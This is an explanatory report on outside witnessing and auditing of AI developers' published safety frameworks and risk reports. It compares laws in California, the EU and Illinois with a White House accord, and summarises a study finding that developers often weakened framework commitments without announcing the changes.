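# Third-party witnessing of AI developers' published safety disclosures

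## What AI developers publish and what an outside witness can attest

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on which dangers they will test for and reports on what the tests found. These documents are on the companies' own websites, where the companies can edit, replace or withdraw them. Third-party witnessing is the idea that outsiders should keep their own record of these documents, attest to what a company published and when, and check the contents where they can get access. Here, a disclosure is any safety commitment or safety report that a developer publishes, and a witness is an outside party that states, under its own name or signature, what it observed about a disclosure.

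As of December 2026, no scheme is known to be running in which several independent witnesses jointly sign AI developers' safety disclosures. Parts of one exist in archives that hold copies, a nonprofit that logs edits, and outside evaluators who test some models before release. Evidence on how a joint scheme would work is therefore indirect, and comes from legal texts, studies of the disclosures, log systems in other fields, theory, experiments on auditors paid by the party they audit, and a few recent cases in which AI companies gave outsiders access.

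### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compared the twelve frameworks then public. All twelve covered safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, at which stronger protections become necessary. Eight gave conditions for halting development.

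OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws (*Path to Astra*). The month before, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was being rewritten.

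Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. The pledge had an exception, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025). Signatories could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree, but they should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

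Twelve developers have published a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, collected every version it could find and still counted twelve in September 2026. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that have not published one. Most of this risk management is voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though California and the European Union now require some publication.

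Developers often revise these documents and sometimes rename them. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine numbered versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Meta's Frontier AI Framework became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in its second version, so anyone tracking these documents needs a better identifier than the title.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, limits and safeguards. Zhu left system cards out of the collection because they describe one moment, whereas a framework is standing policy. A system card can be wrong when it is published, but a developer can publish a framework sincerely and still break it or quietly loosen it a year later.

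Risk reports are newer. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, covering the risk from its models as a group, including unreleased ones. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) is low. The policy behind these reports, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has sections on redacting the published text and on external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

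Developers also make commitments in ordinary announcements. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate Astra's cybersecurity capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A witness who monitored only the framework file would have missed this commitment.

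### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkmoor posts version 1 of its safety framework on 3 March. One sentence reads: "Before we release a model that reaches a capability threshold, an independent organization will test it." Some time in September, Larkmoor replaces the file at the same web address without announcing the change. The title, version number and date on the cover are unchanged, but the sentence now reads "we may invite an independent organization to test it." In October, Larkmoor releases a model called Heron and states in its system card that Heron reached a threshold and that outside testers found its safeguards adequate.

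Larkmoor is fictional, but both halves of the story have real counterparts. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file at the same address or under the same version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a surname, but Meta's March 2025 replacement cut words from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. The first version of OpenAI's framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes doesn't include this one.

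### Five statements a witness could make

An outsider looking at Larkmoor could attest to five quite different things.

| Statement | What the witness needs | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Publication: this text was public at this time | A copy made at the time | That other readers got the same text; that any of it is true |
| Sameness: every reader saw the same text | Copies fetched from many places at once, and a way to compare them | What unsampled readers saw |
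| Change: this is what changed | Both full texts, plus the developer's own account of the revision | Why the text changed; whether practice changed with it |
| Accuracy: the reported results are true | The model, the test records and the unpublished findings | That the tests measured the right thing; that the results still hold |
| Conduct: the developer does what it wrote | Internal decisions and staff, over a period of time | Anything well hidden; future conduct; whether the promise was good enough |

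Publication is the easiest to establish. The witness saves the file and computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the file does. The hash identifies the exact text but not when it was saved, so readers must trust the witness for the date unless the witness published the hash at the time. More frequent saves let the witness date a change more precisely. Someone who saved Larkmoor's page on 1 September and again on 30 September can say only that the swap happened between those dates. A version that nobody saved while it was online may be impossible to recover later. Zhu recovered fourteen files from the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library of old web pages, but could not retrieve three other versions known to have existed.

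It is harder for a witness to attest that everyone received the same text, because a website can send different files to different visitors, which engineers call a split view. If Larkmoor showed the March text to visitors from Brussels and the September text to everyone else, a single witness in Brussels would notice nothing. Two witnesses, one in Brussels and one elsewhere, could prove the split by comparing copies fetched in the same hour. Matching copies would make a split view less likely but cannot rule out one aimed at a reader nobody sampled. Readers can reduce this risk by checking their own copy against a log that several witnesses have cosigned. The witness's statement also has to name the edition, since a developer may openly give reviewers a full risk report and the public a redacted one.

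For a statement of change, software can find every altered word in seconds, but the witness needs a rule for deciding which alterations matter. Zhu calls a change material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the commitment binds, what gets disclosed, or what consequence follows. Larkmoor's change from "will" to "may" is material because it affects how strongly the promise binds. The witness must then look for the old promise elsewhere, because a commitment removed from the framework may survive in a companion document. Some of Anthropic's security-audit commitments moved to a companion document in version 3.0 of its policy.

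A further question is whether the developer's revision account (its own statement of what changed) disclosed the alteration. On Zhu's strict measure, 64% of material changes were not fully identifiable from such accounts. When two AI models recoded a sample of Zhu's data, their agreement with Zhu on which changes were material was 0.94 and 1.00 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it fell to about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced a change. A careful witness would therefore sign the word-by-word comparison separately from any verdict on candour. The comparison requires both texts. Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes a list of changes covering four versions, but when Zhu looked, the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so no reader could check the list.

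None of this requires the developer's permission, but checking a disclosure's accuracy does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and argues that public information is rarely enough to do so. Outsiders seldom learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Witnesses who check whether a disclosure is true, or whether the developer is following it, are assessors, and they usually need private access.

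How much access an assessor needs depends on how sure they want to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, the assessor has a few weeks or months, can query several versions of a model with some safeguards switched off, and sees a limited amount of internal information. The second level takes months at least. The assessor reruns a sample of the company's own tests to confirm that they happened as described, and uses statistical signatures to check that the model being assessed is the one the public gets. In the Larkmoor case, an assessor would ask the outside testers which version of Heron they had, for how long, and whether "adequate" was their word or Larkmoor's.

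Brundage and colleagues expect the two lower levels to catch honest mistakes more readily than deliberate deception. In January 2026, they judged that the two upper levels, which are meant to address deception, were not yet feasible. A new tool or a relaxed filter can also make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks.

Conduct is the most demanding of the five. Anyone can check a few commitments from public evidence, such as whether Heron's system card appeared on the day of release. To check the promise of outside testing, the assessor would want the testers' contract, the dates of their work and the record of the decision to release. At their second level, Brundage and colleagues have assessors read release checklists and decision records and interview staff across the company to learn how decisions happen in practice. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor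 judges the whole company by one well-behaved part. For example, Larkmoor might send Heron to outside testers while its own engineers use a stronger model that no outsider has seen.

Whether an assessor finds that a developer kept its commitments also depends on which version of the text the assessor has. If Larkmoor had released Heron without any outside test, it would have broken its March framework but complied with its September one. Zhu notes that auditors who read only the latest version will judge a developer against its loosened promises without knowing they were loosened. Even an assessor with months of access and many internal records can therefore reach the wrong answer without a copy of the March framework, which anyone could have saved that month.

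### Recording, signing and checking

People who discuss witnessing often conflate recording, signing and checking. Recording means keeping a copy and noting when it was made. Signing means attaching a name or a cryptographic signature to an exact statement, so that the signer cannot easily disown it and nobody else can alter it unnoticed. Checking means comparing a disclosure with evidence about the world. A party can do any one of these without the others. METR, for example, records successive versions of Anthropic's policy in a public index, with a notice that indexing is not endorsement. If METR signed the hash of Larkmoor's March file, it would be vouching only that it had seen the file, and the signature would be just as valid if every claim in the file were false. Readers may well mistake such a signature for approval, so there is good reason to state plainly which of the five statements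 it covers.

Archives are well suited to recording disclosures, and nonprofits and universities can both record them and compare versions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit monitor, logs edits, including unannounced ones, to AI companies' policy documents. Zhu's collection comes with a hash for each retrieved file and a public list of corrections. A developer's own archive is useful but does not make the developer a witness. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic preserves the wording and dates of safety goals it has completed or changed, but readers have to trust Anthropic that the page is complete.

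Checking a disclosure takes different skills from witnessing it, and usually requires the developer's invitation. Specialist evaluators can test a model's reported results. The British and American government institutes have done so before release, and Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the institutes found and developers then fixed. Audit firms are better placed to examine conduct because they routinely read internal records and interview staff, although few of them know AI well. Such work is scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the main developers' frameworks in July 2026 and found that they sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. According to Anthropic's own version history, its policy since April 2026 has let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request external review of risk reports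 and approve the reviewers.

Unlike private witnesses, governments can compel answers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes a division of labour in which companies disclose and government bodies verify. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

In *For AI safety institutes · AI offices · Notified bodies*, a vendor called Hard Witness advertises a product in which a set number of independent witnesses sign the activity logs of a running AI system. This is the closest thing to joint witnessing now on offer, but it covers what a deployed system did rather than what its developer published, and a sales page is weak evidence that anyone uses it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of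 the companies whose disclosures need witnesses, also plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027.

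## Legal texts and pledges: what must be published and checked

Until 2025, developers in the United States and Europe published safety frameworks voluntarily, and no law on such frameworks prohibited a developer from quietly rewriting its own. California now requires large developers to publish them. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must file theirs with a regulator, and from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly outside audit. Six companies have also pledged at the White House to bring in external auditors. These texts increasingly determine what a witness can expect to find on a developer's website and what an assessor can demand to see.

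### Publishing a framework and explaining its changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to a witness fall only on large developers.

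A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore now breaks state law. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, models used only inside the company, and the use of third parties to assess risks. The developer largely decides what to write under each heading. On a plain reading, a company could describe an approach that seldom uses third parties and still comply.

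The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Larkmoor's switch from "will" to "may" would count as material under Zhu's test, but Larkmoor's lawyers might prefer a narrower test.

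A justification also need not list the changes. Larkmoor could write that it had brought its framework into line with current evaluation practice, without quoting the sentence it weakened. It would not have to number its versions, show the differences or keep the March text online. This gap matters because Zhu found that developers' own accounts leave most material changes at least partly unidentified.

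The 30-day period appears to run from the modification, so a developer could work under new rules for up to a month while the old ones remained on its website. A witness who saved the page during that month would have an accurate copy of rules the developer no longer followed.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though it can state that none were. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

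SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. During that time, an investigator with the power to demand the unredacted version could see what a developer had removed from a system card.

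The European rules are stricter about changes to safety frameworks, but developers send the record to a regulator. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must document every framework update with a reason, a version identifier and a date. It must review the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and earlier after a serious incident or if there is good reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it. In the review, the developer must explain any failure to follow the framework and what it did in response.

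The developer must give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, access to the unredacted text of a framework or update within five business days of confirming it. If Larkmoor had signed the Code, it would have had to give its September text a new version identifier, and the AI Office could have read the text about a week later. The public might still not have known about the new text, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to reduce risk. The AI Office may eventually hold the best series of dated framework versions, but outside witnesses will have no right to compare their copies with it.

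Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Where an outsider has to check

SB 53 requires a developer to report how far outsiders were involved, but an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones, but it must then treat their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding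 whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories of the Code must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including those with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available for testing. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Evaluators must normally be free to publish their findings within 30 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described outside evaluation in Europe as recommended but not required, which is fair in that developers can decline to sign the Code.

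Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no counterpart to its audit duty in California's or New York's laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties to publish a framework and to justify changes, copied almost word for word from SB 53, start on the same day. A company that only later qualifies as a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

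The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting services would be disqualified. People disagree about whether banning result-based fees is enough to keep a paid auditor independent.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's publication rules, which include a requirement to follow its own framework. The report must also explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal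 controls, describe the evidence and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those offices can ask for the report itself, but the developer may redact that too. Only the attorney general can bring a case against a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

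If the Act had applied to Larkmoor, an auditor could have asked for the outside testers' contract and the record of the decision to release Heron. The auditor would also have had reason to read both versions of the framework, since the audit covers the duty to justify material modifications. But the audit checks compliance, which is narrower than safety. An auditor can examine a release decision by reading records, and the Act does not require the auditor to test the model.

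SB 53 and the Illinois Act also set no minimum length for any testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be, because at present "the companies can almost dictate terms". Several evaluation organizations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

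### Approving the auditors

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government has approved to assess AI systems. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares IVOs to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on what they sign. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The three states the article groups together, Illinois, California and Virginia, have done very different things, and only Illinois requires anyone to undergo an audit.

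California passed two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical expertise and whether it depends on the developer for its operations or management. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the findings. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but need not include what it found at any company.

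SB 813 expressly leaves developers free not to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An audit that meets the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, which may be the main incentive to commission one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety.

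The other law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit after 1 January 2029 without joining a state registry (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely voluntary safety test would probably fall outside the definition.

AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of these texts. Auditors may not review systems they helped build, or assign anyone who worked on the same matter for the developer in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the developer during the audit, and an earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Every auditor must give the developer a signed and dated report that describes, among other things, what the auditor could not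 see. AB 1405 does not require the developer to publish this report.

Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. Its bill as introduced would have let IVOs apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), a page from a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to take up a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

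Licensing would let a public authority remove a bad auditor. Developers would still choose their own auditor, but only from an approved list.

### The White House accord and federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that Trump called it "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent committee of its board receive their reports.

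The words "auditor or evaluator" don't specify what expertise is needed, and a firm that is good at testing models may be poorly equipped to examine a company. The accord defines the task as assessing whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a check on conduct, but the standard is each company's own intentions. The four layers include no promise to publish the results.

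On 3 December, the signers met administration officials and agreed to a timetable. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

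Some critics doubt that a pledge can do this job. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet and society, told AP that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft dated July and sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, provides for federal oversight of frontier AI and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits, risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI had presented a sequence of obligations as a list, and that the most important requirements depend on unstated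 prerequisites.

The White House has worked on a process for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August that participation would be voluntary and that only a select group of companies would see the details. Without those details, an outside witness could not tell what standard a model had met.

None of these texts removes the technical difficulty of checking a model, and neither does a legal duty to hire an assessor. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by a civil-liberties group, notes that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend.

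### The texts compared

The table compares the main texts with the five statements a witness could make. It omits California's two auditor laws and Virginia's study because none of them requires a developer to disclose anything or submit to a check.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In use; Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules since August 2026 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Signed; voluntary |
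| Publication | Framework and model reports on the developer's site | Full framework to the AI Office; public summaries where needed | As SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | No duty |
| Sameness | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Change | Modified text and justification within 30 days | Reason, version and date for every update | As SB 53, with compliance audited | No duty |
| Accuracy | Ban on false statements; extent of outside evaluation reported | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Ban on false statements; auditor sees unredacted texts | Auditor or evaluator checks monitoring and detection |
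| Conduct | Duty to follow own framework; no required outside check | Yearly review by the developer | Yearly outside audit | Outside assessment of controls, reported to the board |

The row for sameness is empty because no outsider has the job of checking whether a developer shows the same framework to readers in different countries. Showing them different frameworks might break the duty to publish conspicuously or the ban on misleading statements.

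None of the texts requires several witnesses to sign the same statement. An Illinois audit needs one lead auditor's signature, and each signer of the accord needs one auditor or evaluator. The Code comes closest, since it calls for a sufficient number of evaluators after release, but they work separately and have no joint finding to sign.

No text requires an auditor that the developer did not choose. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can do so when it needs information or suspects a systemic risk, so most models may never be evaluated this way.

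None of the texts requires a tamper-evident record, in which any later alteration would show. Developers don't have to publish a hash of their framework or deposit a dated copy in a public log. California and Illinois require them to keep unredacted documents for five years, and Illinois requires them to keep audit reports for longer. Under the Code, signatories must protect their model documentation from unauthorized changes, but changes the developer makes are authorized. The Illinois auditor has a legal right to every necessary document, but would still have to get Larkmoor's March framework from Larkmoor's own files or from an outsider who had happened to save it.

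## Document studies: changes to safety frameworks that developers did not announce

When a developer revises its safety framework, readers have to rely on the developer's own account of the changes unless they compare two long documents themselves. Zhu examined how much those accounts leave out. The study covers 43 framework files from twelve developers, including replacements published without a new version number. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave nineteen consecutive pairs. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs commitment by commitment.

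### Tracing the commitments

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we will test" and "we may test" both qualify. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage in the later version that covered the same practice, and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the later version counted as additions. A commitment that had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. The final list had 710 entries.

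Zhu then counted a material change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change counted as partly announced if the developer had mentioned the commitment, or a recognizable group of commitments it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. It counted as silent if the developer had published an account but mentioned neither the commitment nor such a group in it.

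The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes between the two versions. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which includes partly announced changes, is therefore 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 31% (27 of 86).

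In the post accompanying version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" and separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Zhu counted the end of the pledge to pause training as announced, because a reader of the post would learn of it. The old version had also required a comprehensive assessment after certain triggers, including a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources and efficiency behind a model. Anthropic's post gave the new schedule for risk reports but did not mention dropping the fourfold trigger, so that change was partly announced. Anthropic also removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention the removal.

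### How much the accounts left out

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were only partly announced, meaning a reader would know roughly where to look but not what had changed. The lenient count includes only the silent changes, for a rate of 30%. The strict count includes both groups, for a total of 252 changes, or 64%.

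| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
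| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The other four traced revisions were all xAI's. The company published no account of any of them, so they have no rate.

Some of the unannounced changes were large. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, it said it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 this became "substantially accelerating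 from historical rates", which has no number that an outsider could check. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

Developers do sometimes say plainly that they have loosened a commitment. Meta wrote in its change log that it had changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

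California's requirement that developers justify material modifications took effect in January 2026 and has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before that date and 67% for the five completed after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

### Prose, lists and redlines

Longer accounts were not generally more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but only three separate items. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate fell as the number of items rose, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions). The correlation with the number of words was weaker, at −0.24. The strict rate was 70% for narrative accounts and 61% for lists, but Zhu could not rule out chance, because 13% of the 56 possible ways of labelling three of the eight revisions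 "narrative" produced a gap at least as large.

A redline is a copy of the new text with every deletion and insertion marked. It shows changes that a prose summary might omit because the author didn't notice them or think them worth mentioning. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which it calls a "comprehensive rewrite" in its version history.

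Zhu traced Anthropic's next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, in full to test whether a redline shows every change. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, four weakenings and one addition, and the redline marked all five. Readers who had only Anthropic's prose accounts could not have fully identified two of them. In the version history, Anthropic described "two minor updates" that it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. Both prose accounts omitted a change that affected which unreleased models a risk report has to cover.

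For two of the five changes, the redline showed the altered words but not whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and Anthropic did not explain this elsewhere.

### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve traced revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions, and the 75% share would be between 67% and 78% if any one developer were left out.

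Developers also added 173 new commitments, which the 75% does not include. If these are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

Developers reported weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. On the lenient count, the shares were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers were about equally likely to omit either kind of change entirely, but with weakenings they were more likely to mention the general topic without saying how the commitment had changed.

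This is weaker evidence of concealment than the headline figures suggest, and Zhu does not infer intent. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle launch suggests one possible explanation. Nobody in a specialized organization sees the whole, so the people who write a change list record what they meant to change and overlook the rest. That would make change lists incomplete, but it wouldn't make them more likely to omit weakenings than other changes. Zhu thinks the pattern is better explained by organizations telling outsiders about what they add and saying less about what they loosen. This could happen without any plan to deceive, since staff may be keener to write about new measures.

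Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, followed revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind and noted that a company could strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes, so a looser text does not prove looser practice. One of their examples is close to the Larkmoor case. In February 2025, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, which try to defeat a system's protections. By August it said only that it "may also provide" vetted red teams with unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

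### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding. Other Claude models, or fresh copies of the same one, served as the second coder in all later checks. Zhu resolved the disagreements, but had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. No other person independently coded any of the changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 material changes behind the main result, so a human check of those changes would be especially useful.

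Corrections to the coding lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu moved about 80 changes from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate deserves less weight because it depends heavily on how specific a passing mention must be to count.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a coder splits one promise into three and the developer described them only as a group, one poorly reported change is counted as three. Zhu therefore recounted by document section, which gave 170 units. The strict rate was 49% when one announced change made the whole section count as announced, and 58% when a section counted as silent if most of its changes were silent.

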